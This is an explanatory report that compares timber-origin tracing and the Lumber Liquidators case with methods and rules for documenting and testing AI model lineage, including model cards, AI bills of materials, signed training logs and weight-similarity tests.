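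### Testing the claim that wood is not Russian

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU and Britain banned wood from Russia and Belarus, which had supplied 12% of the EU's wood product imports by weight in 2021. Trade through other countries then rose, which suggests that some sellers were disguising the origin of their wood. Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues built a test for such cases in *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion* (2024).

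The reference set consisted of 929 samples of birch, beech, pine and oak from trees at known locations in eastern Europe. A laboratory measured isotope ratios and trace elements in each, which left 20 usable values per sample. A statistical model then estimated the values between the sampled locations, with more uncertainty where samples were sparse. The resulting map predicts these values for wood from any point in the region.

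To check a seller's claim, the researchers compare the wood with every point on the map inside the claimed country. For each point they calculate

*S* = sum over the 20 values of ((measured − predicted) ÷ uncertainty)²

If the wood grew at that point, *S* should exceed about 31 only one time in twenty. The researchers reject the claim only if *S* is above this limit at every point in the country. A large country with a varied climate is therefore much harder to rule out than a single plot, because it is more likely to contain at least one point where *S* is within the limit.

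The team tested the method on birch, which they considered the main risk. They assigned each reference sample a false country of origin, and the test rejected 40% of these claims. When the claims named a small area, a quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude across, it rejected 60%. The rejection rate rose from 59% to 82% for Russian wood but reached only 47% for Belarusian wood. The share of true claims wrongly rejected also rose, from 4% to 10%.

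These rates look good until someone applies them to a real port. Suppose 1,000 shipments arrive and 50 have a false origin:

| | Claim names a country | Claim names a small area |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected, out of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| True claims rejected, out of 950 | 38 | 95 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 34% | 24% |

Most importers whose claims fail an isotope test would be honest, so a failed test is a good reason to ask for more documents but a poor basis for a conviction. A larger share of rejections would be correct if inspectors tested only shipments that already looked suspicious. If half of the tested shipments had false origin claims, about 86% of the rejections of small-area claims would be correct.

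The method is weakest at distinguishing wood from neighbouring countries, where smugglers would find it easiest to cheat. Ukrainian wood declared as Romanian often passes the test, while Russian wood declared as Slovak usually fails. The Russian results come from only 24 samples, none from central or eastern Russia. The false claims were simulated with solid wood from known trees, whereas a sheet of plywood may combine layers from several forests. Mortier and colleagues also tried to predict where a sample grew without using a declared origin. The predictions were off by about 180 to 230 kilometres on average, and the 95% confidence area for birch was about the size of Finland.

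Several of these problems come from having too few reference samples, so more would help. Lineage tests on model weights have an advantage here, because the reference for an open-weight model is the weight file itself. If a model's maker keeps the weights private, the tester has no reference unless the maker cooperates.

### The Lumber Liquidators case

The best-known Lacey Act prosecution involved Lumber Liquidators, then the largest specialist flooring retailer in North America. Between 2011 and 2013 it bought oak flooring from Chinese manufacturers who used wood from the Russian Far East, where illegal logging was common. U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2015), which the company accepted as true, describes four kinds of false or impossible paperwork:

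1. **Mongolian oak from Germany.** Declarations for 23 shipments gave Germany as the country of harvest. Mongolian oak doesn't grow there. An employee pointed this out in an email in February 2013, and the company then imported 12 more shipments with an equally impossible origin.
2. **Russian oak as Welsh oak.** Another supplier's certificates correctly identified Mongolian oak from Russia. The company's declarations for 35 shipments nevertheless called it Welsh oak, a low-risk European species.
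3. **One permit for a small forest's worth of wood.** The same supplier provided a logging permit for 373 cubic metres, of which perhaps 300 would be good enough for flooring. The company imported about 2,495 cubic metres under it, more than eight times the usable amount.
4. **Burmese wood as mahogany.** Six shipments of supposed Indonesian mahogany were merpauh, a different tree, from Myanmar. The supplier said it had made the switch to meet the company's price.

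The company had a compliance manual that warned about nearly all of this. It listed Russian oak in the highest risk category and required proof of harvest before shipment. But some of the employees responsible for Lacey Act compliance didn't know the manual existed. The company's orders of Russian oak grew from two in the first quarter of 2011 to nearly 60 in the third quarter of 2013.

Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to one felony, for importing goods through false statements, and four misdemeanours under the Lacey Act. It never admitted to breaking the law on purpose, and prosecutors didn't need it to. For the felony, it was enough that, after the email, the company had no reasonable cause to believe the German declarations, and for the misdemeanours, that it had failed to take due care. A compliance manual that nobody follows can be used against a company in court because it proves the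 company knew what due care required. The same logic could apply to a company that buys AI models and ignores its own warnings about an undocumented parent model.

Lumber Liquidators' penalties for illegally importing hardwood totaled $13.15 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lumber Liquidators Inc. Sentenced for Illegal Importation of Hardwood*. The case brought the first felony conviction over illegal timber. The company had made at most about $6 million in profit on the shipments covered by the charges. Earlier cases had been milder. The guitar maker Gibson, for example, settled with the department in 2012 over wood from Madagascar and India.

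According to the statement of facts, investigators found contradictions between documents the company already had, or between those documents and a public website about where trees grow. The statement mentions no laboratory tests; testing came in afterwards. Pillsbury's *Lacey Act Lessons from the Lumber Liquidators $13 Million*, a law firm's commentary, lists random species checks among the plea agreement's conditions, along with in-person supplier audits and quarterly visits to riskier suppliers. Part of the money was to fund a device that border officers could use to identify wood.

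Earlier testing would have caught some of the lies. Microscopy could have exposed the false mahogany, since merpauh belongs to a different genus. It would probably not have separated Mongolian oak from Welsh oak, though DNA or isotope tests might have. No laboratory test could have detected the overused permit, because the wood was the right species from roughly the right place, and current methods can't tell a licensed patch of forest from the unlicensed one beside it. Only arithmetic revealed the overuse, and it worked because a forest holds a limited number of trees. A model can be copied without limit, so people investigating false lineage claims would have to rely more on contradictory documents and on tests.

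### Less illegal wood, or a longer route?

All figures for the illegal wood trade are estimates, because importers do not label the wood as illegal. A 2012 report by Interpol and the UN Environment Programme estimated that 15% to 30% of wood traded worldwide was illegal, as Kugler notes. That range is too wide to show whether the American and European laws have reduced the trade. Even if one country's illegal imports clearly fell, the wood could have gone to other buyers.

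Ipê, a high-risk species, kept selling in the strict markets, which suggests that exporters had not mostly moved to less demanding ones. Franca and colleagues cite estimates that Brazil exports 92% of its ipê, with 44% going to the EU and 35% to the United States. Both had banned illegal timber by then, yet they paid well for some of the highest-risk species. For the most valuable wood, obtaining good paperwork seems to have been easier than finding new customers. Sellers of cheaper wood may behave differently, since they gain less from laundering it.

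Processing wood in another country can hide where it came from. Lumber Liquidators' oak entered China from Russia as timber and left as flooring with a new declared origin. In 2017, China and Vietnam supplied about two-thirds of America's imported wooden furniture by value, and both process logs from all over the world. Under a ban on Russian wood, direct imports will fall whether the wood stays in Russia or arrives as a Chinese table. The trade figures after 2022 can't show which happened, so a test on the finished product is worth having even when it misses many false claims.

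The Timber Regulation applied across the EU, but each member state appointed its own inspectors and set its own penalties, which left a further gap at the EU's border. In 2017 the European Commission took formal action against Belgium, home to the large port of Antwerp, because its authorities were checking too few importers. Once wood has entered one member state, it can move freely to the rest, so illegal timber could reach countries with careful inspectors through countries that checked too little.

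The Deforestation Regulation, as adopted in 2023, tries to fix this with minimum inspection rates. Each year, every member state must check at least 9% of the companies that buy from high-risk countries, 3% of those that buy from standard-risk countries and 1% of those that buy from low-risk ones. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the EU. World Resources Institute's *European Commission Delivers Clear Plan to Advance EUDR Implementation* (2026) welcomes the Commission's emphasis on consistent application across the member states. However, the inspection rates do not specify how many planks inspectors must send to a laboratory.

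## Written records of where a model came from

An isotope test on timber works best when the seller has named the forest it came from, because the laboratory then has a specific claim to check. Sellers of AI models can similarly state which earlier models theirs were built from, in places ranging from a Hugging Face page to a declaration in a federal contract. In nearly all of these places, the only source for that information is the person who made the model.

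### Model cards and the base-model field

A model card is a page that describes what a model is for, how its maker trained it and where it tends to fail. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face displays the card as each model's front page. The card's file begins with machine-readable fields, including one for the base model. The start-up behind Birch would enter Alder's name there and could add that Birch is a fine-tune. For Cedar, the hobbyist would list both Birch and Maple and choose "merge". Hugging Face then adds the model to its parents' family trees. The site does not compare the weights, so an uploader can name the wrong parent or leave the field empty.

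Even an honest entry may be imprecise. The field records a model's name but not its version, so if Alder's maker replaces its files next month, Birch's card will point to weights that Birch wasn't built from. The available relations are fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version, so Elm's vendor has no suitable option for a distilled model.

Cards also get shorter from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues treat this as a decline in documentation, which seems right for a model's risks and limitations. But automation may help with lineage, because training software can record the name of the parent model it loaded without relying on the developer's memory.

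### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) holds similar information in a fixed format that software can search. If somebody found a backdoor in Alder, a hospital with good AI-BOMs could, that same day, look up every product that contains one of Alder's descendants. The supplier's engineers produce the file, often with a scanning tool, and the buyer decides whether to check it.

Two open formats are widely used. In SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, a supplier lists each model as a package and connects the packages with labelled relationships. Cedar's file would use the label "descendantOf" to link Cedar to Birch and Maple, and the label "trainedOn" can link a model to a dataset. In CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, each component can have a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors. Each ancestor can have its own pedigree, so Dogwood's file could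 contain the whole tree back to Alder. Both formats can also record a digital fingerprint of each file, which would identify the exact version of Alder.

The ancestry fields are optional, so a file that lists Dogwood with no ancestors will pass a format check. Suppliers can at least mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown, which gives the buyer something to ask about. The format also allows Elm's vendor either to enter Dogwood as an ancestor or to list a dataset of two million answers without saying which model wrote them.

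The two House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended an AI-BOM and a standard for model provenance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Their case rests partly on how little companies' ordinary records show. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted a family only if running it had cost $5,000 or more, so smaller uses were left out. DoorDash's purchasing records would not have shown the models either, because it had never paid a Chinese developer.

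### What the EU requires

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and hand it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 includes a standard form for the documentation. A provider that modified an existing general-purpose model enters that model's name and version on the form's "model dependencies" line.

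The provider must also publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template for this summary covers distillation, so a provider that trained its model on text generated by other general-purpose models names any of those models that are on the market. The summary is the only EU record of a model's ancestry that is certain to be public.

Hardly anyone in the Alder chain would have to fill in these forms. Alder's maker needs no technical documentation if its licence counts as free and open-source, unless Alder is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk under the act. The start-up's light fine-tune would use far less computing power than the threshold at which the act treats someone who modifies a model as a provider. The hobbyist and the hosting firm did no training, and Elm is probably too small and specialised to count as a general-purpose model. That leaves only Alder's public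 summary, and Alder has no parent model to report.

### Declarations to American agencies

American agencies impose their requirements through contracts. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The first draft was very strict. It defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States, and it banned foreign systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", as quoted in JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors*. To comply, Elm's vendor might have had to establish the nationality of everyone from Alder's maker to the stranger who uploaded Maple.

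GSA then retreated in a second draft, which screened foreign ownership according to risk. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed that change but said the obligations the draft would pass down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm's summary, contractors must make their best efforts to vet subcontractors, show compliance through documents that include subcontractors' attestations, and report a material violation within 72 hours.

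The clause still has requirements on origin and foreign control. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors need not pass them on for "fully open" models, whose makers publish their training data and code as well as their weights. Models with only public weights are not exempt. The distinction makes sense for lineage because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made.

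But attestations would cover only part of a model's lineage. The clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and handles government data. The hosting firm that made Dogwood does neither. If a federal hospital bought Elm, the vendor could collect an attestation from every subcontractor without asking anyone about Dogwood, let alone Alder. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final definition largely takes that approach.

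In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. According to the Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials hoped to discourage such use without restricting it, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Like the conflict-minerals rule, a disclosure requirement would rely on publicity, and it could give companies the same reason to drop a supplier instead of investigating it.

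### What a signature proves

Someone could alter a card or an AI-BOM after its author finished it, or swap the model file it describes. Cryptography can reveal both kinds of tampering. The first tool is a *hash*, a fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Changing one of Alder's 30 billion weights from 0.4127 to 0.4131 would produce a completely different hash.

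A *signature* connects a hash to a person or company. The signer holds two matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may use. For Birch, the procedure would go like this:

1. The start-up computes the hash of every file in Birch and lists the hashes in a document called a manifest. It can add statements, such as "fine-tuned from Alder".
2. It hashes the manifest and combines the result with its private key. The output is the signature.
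3. It publishes the files, the manifest and the signature, along with a certificate in which a third party confirms that the public key belongs to the start-up.
4. The hobbyist downloads everything, recomputes the hashes of the files and compares them with the manifest.
5. The hobbyist applies the public key to the signature. If the result matches the manifest's hash, whoever holds the private key signed exactly this manifest.

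A toy version of RSA, one of the standard methods, shows how steps 2 and 5 fit together. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the manifest's hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. To check it, the hobbyist divides 16³ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original hash. If someone had altered the manifest so that its hash became 5, the remainder would not match the new hash. Anyone can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits.

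The hobbyist now knows that the start-up released these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether Birch came from Alder. If the start-up had written "trained from scratch" in the manifest, every check would still have passed. Kimberley certificates have the same weakness, since a genuine certificate can accompany the wrong stones. The signature would still help a prosecutor, because the start-up could hardly deny making the statement.

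Hashes alone also cannot show that one model descends from another. A matching hash identifies an exact copy, but even a trivial change to the file produces a different hash. Birch's weights are nearly identical to Alder's, for example, but their hashes look unrelated.

### Logging the training run

A signed log of the training run would give an inspector much more to check than one sentence in a manifest. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals in files called checkpoints. For each interval, the log records the hashes of the starting weights, the training data, the code and the finishing weights. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an early entry would change every later one. A developer that sends the newest hash to a public timestamping service every day cannot quietly rewrite the log afterwards.

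The log's first entry is the most useful for tracing lineage. A model trained from scratch starts with random numbers that a program generates from a recorded seed. An inspector can rerun the program to get the same numbers. Birch's log would start with Alder's hash instead. To check a later entry, the inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training for that interval and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called proof-of-learning, in 2021.

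Suppose Alder's maker divides its training run into 1,000 equal intervals, and an inspector repeats ten of them picked at random. This would take about 1% of the original computation. But a cheat needs only one false interval, in which random weights suddenly become a copy of another company's model, and the inspector would have only a 1% chance of picking it. Jia and colleagues therefore had the inspector pick the intervals in which the weights changed most. A cheat can respond by spreading the change over many intervals. Other researchers later produced false logs that passed the checks, using much less computation than honest training. They could do this because repeated training rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to accept small differences.

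Storage would be affordable. With a common training method, a checkpoint that allows training to resume takes about 14 bytes per weight, because it includes the method's working values:

30 × 10⁹ weights × 14 bytes = 420 gigabytes

A thousand checkpoints would fill 420 terabytes and cost about $8,400 a month to store at $20 a terabyte. Training Alder on 6 trillion tokens would cost roughly $2.3 million at the chip speed and price used earlier for the light fine-tune, so storing the checkpoints for a year would add between 4% and 5%. Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than storage, because the inspector needs the training data and the code, which many companies guard more closely than their weights.

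Logs of steps that involve no training take less work and are more convincing. Cedar is the average of two files, Birch and Maple. If the hobbyist recorded their hashes, the proportions and the software version, anyone with both files could repeat the averaging on an ordinary computer and should get a file with Cedar's exact hash. The same is true of most quantization. A regulator could reasonably start by requiring records for these steps.

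Distillation is harder to log because a log could prove that the vendor trained Elm on a particular set of two million answers, but not that Dogwood wrote them. Developers also cannot retroactively create trustworthy logs for the millions of models already in circulation.

### How often a record survives

A buyer at the end of the chain needs every earlier developer to have passed the information on. Five developers stand behind the hospital's appointment assistant: Alder's maker, the start-up, the hobbyist, the hosting firm and Elm's vendor. If each independently passes on the full ancestry with probability 0.8, the chance that it reaches the hospital is

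0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or 33%. If the hospital also wants to know where Maple came from, Maple's maker has to cooperate too, and the chance falls to 26%.

The next table gives the chance for other levels of reliability and longer chains. A chain of forty developers is extreme, but Laufer and colleagues found family trees almost 40 generations deep.

| Chance that each developer passes on the full ancestry | 5 developers | 10 developers | 40 developers |
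|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 67% |

Assuming independence is a simplification. Careful developers may prefer well-documented parent models, which would raise the overall chance above 33%. But regulators are most concerned about chains in which someone has a reason to break the record, and for those the chance could be close to zero.

Nobody knows the true figure for each step, because counting the declared links on Hugging Face doesn't show how many are missing. Licences offer an indirect measure. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them, or about 48,000.

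Some of those changes are lawful, but others remove a clue to the model's origin. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the licence. When descendants of Gemma change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that don't require a copy of the Gemma licence.

More information disappears when developers put a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive licence terms by releasing the result under permissive ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 15%, which counts licence changes in any direction, but it suggests that licence terms are especially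 likely to be lost at the step closest to the buyer.

Jewitt and colleagues also built a program with almost 200 licence rules that can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. A tool like this would be a cheap way to help developers who are merely careless, but it can't do much if a developer never recorded which model the application uses.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor's maker, Anysphere, knew that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. When it launched the model on 19 March 2026, it described the training as "continued pre-training of a base model" combined with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. A careful reader could tell from this that Composer 2 was built on another model, but not which one. In an April letter to Anysphere, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist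 Party (2026) said Cursor had more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers. They might still not know the base model's name if one user had not inspected the program's traffic.

Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Aman Sanger, the co-founder who had called the omission a mistake, promised clearer provenance information in future announcements. Moonshot AI congratulated the Cursor team in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

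So the companies involved all knew which base model was used, and only the customers didn't. The usual problem with conflict minerals is the reverse, because the final seller often can't get an answer from its own suppliers. If a business customer had asked Anysphere to name the base model, under a contract that penalized false answers, it would probably have found out. A disclosure rule should work best in cases like this.

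In March 2026, the records described above would not have shown ordinary Cursor users that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Anysphere had not published Composer 2's weights on Hugging Face, so there was no base-model field. American law did not require an AI-BOM, and the GSA clause was seven months away. In Europe, Anysphere had probably used enough computing to become a provider, and it would then have had to list Kimi K2.5 under "model dependencies". But that form is for officials and for companies that build on the model, so ordinary users would not have seen it.

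On 29 April the chairmen of the two committees opened their investigation with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They gave Anysphere two weeks to produce its documents on how it had chosen Kimi, including the alternatives it had considered and any messages about whether and when to tell customers. They also asked for the results of any search for backdoors in the Chinese models it used, or its reasons for not searching. Finally, they asked what Anysphere had done to show users the identity and country of origin of every model at the moment the model processed their data. That would be stricter disclosure than any of the existing records provide.

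Airbnb had been more open. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap" when explaining the company's customer service agent, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The committees still investigated Airbnb. By November, Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Other companies could reasonably conclude from the two cases that declaring a Chinese base model invites scrutiny, and that concealing one avoids it unless somebody finds out.

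## Testing lineage by comparing weights

A company that publishes a model's weights also publishes evidence of where they came from, even if its website doesn't name the base model. Anyone with the files of two models can compare them without relying on the model card.

### Why related models stay alike

A model's weights start as random numbers. If two laboratories train the same architecture on the same text but draw different starting numbers, a given weight might begin at 0.013 in one model and −0.021 in the other. Training improves both models without making their weights converge, because a vast number of different sets of weights predict text about equally well. But fine-tuning an existing model usually changes each weight only slightly, as it did in Birch.

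The simplest comparison is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists of weights. It is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For unrelated lists of *n* numbers scattered around zero, chance typically produces a value of about 1/√*n*. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is

1 ÷ √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.00001

so even a similarity of 0.1 would be thousands of times larger than chance. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool that estimates this figure from a sample of the weights. They compared a four-bit copy of Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, with the original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

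Someone can spoil this comparison without changing what the model does. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which each combine the layer's inputs and pass on a result. Suppose a layer has only two. Unit 1 multiplies its input by 2, and its result counts three times towards the output. Unit 2 multiplies its input by 5, and its result counts seven times. For an input of 1, the output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 41. If someone swaps the two units, the output is 5 × 7 + 2 × 3, still 41. But the list of incoming weights has changed from (2, 5) to (5, 2), and the cosine similarity between those lists is only 0.69.

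Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 feed-forward units, which can be reordered without changing the model's output. A sound test must therefore match each unit with its counterpart before comparing weights, or measure something that reordering cannot change.

### A test of independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the reordering as part of its test. The null hypothesis, the assumption the evidence has to overturn, is that two models started training from independent random weights. Copying weights violates it, but sharing an architecture or training text does not. A student that starts from random weights also counts as independent of its teacher, so this test could not link Elm to Dogwood.

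To test whether Birch came from Alder, an inspector would do the following:

1. Measure the distance between Alder's weights and Birch's in each layer, and add up the distances.
2. Make 99 copies of Alder, each with its hidden units in a new random order. Every copy gives the same answers as Alder.
3. Measure the distance from each copy to Birch.
4. Count the copies that are at least as close to Birch as Alder is.

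If the models are independent, the order of Alder's units has nothing to do with Birch, so the original is equally likely to finish anywhere from first to last among the 100. If Birch came from Alder, unit 1 in Birch still resembles unit 1 in Alder, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The result is a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of copies at least as similar) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

This is the chance that the original would rank so high if the models were independent. For Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, whose makers copied Llama's design but trained their own weights, *p* was 0.26. That is the value the formula gives if 25 of the 99 copies are at least as close as the original. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, a fine-tune of it, *p* was 0.01, which is the lowest possible result with 99 copies:

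(1 + 0) ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.01

A regulator would need much stronger evidence than a *p* of 0.01. If it compared 950 models that really were trained from scratch with 1,000 known base models, it would test 950,000 pairs and expect about 9,500 false matches at that threshold. A threshold of one in a billion would almost certainly produce none, but reaching it this way would take a billion copies.

To avoid the copies, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the partners have the same position. With five units, a random pairing has a 1 in 120 chance of putting them all in the right order. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, an orderly pairing is practically impossible by chance. For related models, the combined *p* fell below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle.

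### The exact test and the robust one

The p-values from this procedure are exact, which guarantees the false positive rate, as long as the training of one of the two models treated all hidden units alike. Ordinary training does this, but giving each unit its own learning rate would not. The guarantee needs no assumption about the other model, so Alder's maker could test a stranger's model and rely on a positive result without having to trust the stranger. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the stranger could have copied the units and then shuffled them. The exact test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

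Zhu and colleagues' robust test drops these requirements. In most recent language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, known as the gate and the up-projection, and multiplies their results. Anyone who reorders the gates must reorder the up-projections in the same way, or the model stops working. The robust test therefore runs text through both models, pairs their units once by gate activity and once by up-projection activity, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They should agree if the models are related, even if someone has shuffled the units, but there is no reason for them to agree otherwise. This version has no mathematical guarantee, so researchers have to measure its error rate in experiments.

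The main experiment used 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Both the exact and the robust tests identified all 69. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the robust test's p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The hardest related case was probably Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens of further training. The tests still clearly linked it to Llama 2, even though that further training equals 37.5% of Llama 2's own, enough to pass the European Commission's one-third threshold.

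Zhu and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. This is a good check against false accusations, because rival companies' models would seldom be so alike. The robust test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training went on, none of them near the values for related models. The steady fall is probably chance, but the experiment is worth repeating for longer because it stopped after 18 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern training run.

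The robust test can also compare individual layers. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 layers probably supplied each of the smaller model's 28 layers. They also found that StripedHyena 7B shared only some parts with Mistral 7B, which has a different architecture. An inspector could use the same method on Dogwood, which lacks a fifth of Cedar's layers.

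A positive result shows that two models are connected, but not which, if either, came from the other. Birch and Maple would fail the test of independence because both came from Alder, although neither came from the other. The test could also conflict with Cisco's definition of descent. Two training runs from the same random seed start with identical weights, so the test might link them, but Cisco treats them as unrelated because neither inherited trained weights.

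### Fingerprints and the step where they fade

A fingerprint condenses a model into a few numbers that should survive modification. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from quantities that stay the same when weights are reordered or rescaled. In attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, certain pairs of weight matrices affect the output only through their product. Doubling every weight in the first matrix and halving every weight in the second leaves the product unchanged, just as 6 × 4 equals 12 × 2. The fingerprint consists of the product's largest singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. It uses the largest because fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones.

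The table gives some of Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B. On their scale, an identical model scores about 0.976, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Cosine similarity of weights | Spectral fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Chat fine-tune (Vicuna) | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Long further training (Llemma) | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Same model with its units reordered | 0.386 | 0.976 |
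| 70% of individual weights pruned, then retrained | 0.783 | 0.965 |
| Merge with another fine-tune | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Expansion to several parallel copies of some layers (Camelidae) | 0.020 | 0.976 |
| Whole units and layers cut, then retrained (Sheared-Llama 1.3B) | 0.000 | 0.889 |
| Unrelated model (Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated model (OPT 6.7B) | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Merging and light fine-tuning barely affect either measure. Long further training halves the cosine similarity to 0.505, which is still far above what chance would produce. Removing whole units or layers makes the cosine similarity collapse, because the remaining weights no longer line up with their counterparts in the original.

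*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) separates the effect of structured pruning from that of the retraining that follows. It compares Llama 2 7B with pruned models immediately after pruning, after further pretraining, and after subsequent fine-tuning. Cosine similarity between the weights falls almost to zero at the first stage, and a second weight-based measure stays below 0.58 at all three. Pruning alone is therefore enough to hide the relationship from these measures.

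But the pruned weights still contain evidence of their origin. Zhu and colleagues matched layers of the Sheared-Llama models to layers of Llama 2 after pairing their units. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports stable similarity after pruning, using singular values from a different part of the model. It reports the same result after "distillation-related modifications", which presumably means student models that started from an existing model's weights.

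A weakness of the spectral fingerprint is that someone has to choose the cut-off for calling two models related. OPT has no connection with Llama 2 but scores 0.503, while the pruned model scores 0.889, so the cut-off has to fall between them. Wang and colleagues had only 55 pairs of models to base that choice on, and a regulator would want far more before accusing anyone.

Other methods compare how two models process the same text internally, which again requires the weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one of these methods, REEF, gave the unrelated models Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 6B a similarity of 0.830, while an expanded descendant of Mistral scored only 0.850. *FNF* (2026) found that centred kernel alignment, the measure REEF relies on, consistently gave unrelated models high scores. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between related and unrelated models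 by recording how attention shifts between two almost identical prompts. With 60 prompt pairs, related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated ones below 0.22, including after fine-tuning, pruning and merging.

### Recovering merges and family trees

An inspector often has no particular parent model in mind. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a suspect model with 37 stored base models, and needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of the suspect model to do so. For a model with 7 billion weights, which would be about 15 gigabytes to download in full, this takes about two minutes on a laptop. In tests on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, the tool ranked the correct parent first every time. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

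That is a good result from a small sample. When 107 trials produce no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 107, or about 2.8%, by the usual rule of thumb. At that rate, testing 1,000 honest models would produce about 28 false accusations, even if the inspector compared each model with only one base. Bin Adil and Aamir say that their perfect score means only "no errors at this scale".

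The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge. Take the single weight followed earlier. Alder's value was 0.4127, Birch's 0.4131, Maple's 0.4119 and Cedar's 0.4125. If Cedar contains a share *b* of Birch and *m* of Maple, with any remainder from Alder, then

Cedar − Alder = *b* × (Birch − Alder) + *m* × (Maple − Alder)

−0.0002 = *b* × 0.0004 + *m* × (−0.0008)

Equal shares of a half fit this equation, but so do many other pairs of numbers. About half a million sampled weights give as many equations, and normally only one pair fits them well. Subtracting the common ancestor's weights is essential because Birch and Maple are otherwise almost identical, and their separate shares can't be determined from the equations.

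Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, a merged model whose maker had published the parent models' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Their estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. If a law covered only merges containing more than, say, 10% of a banned model, an inspector could use this method to check the share a seller reported.

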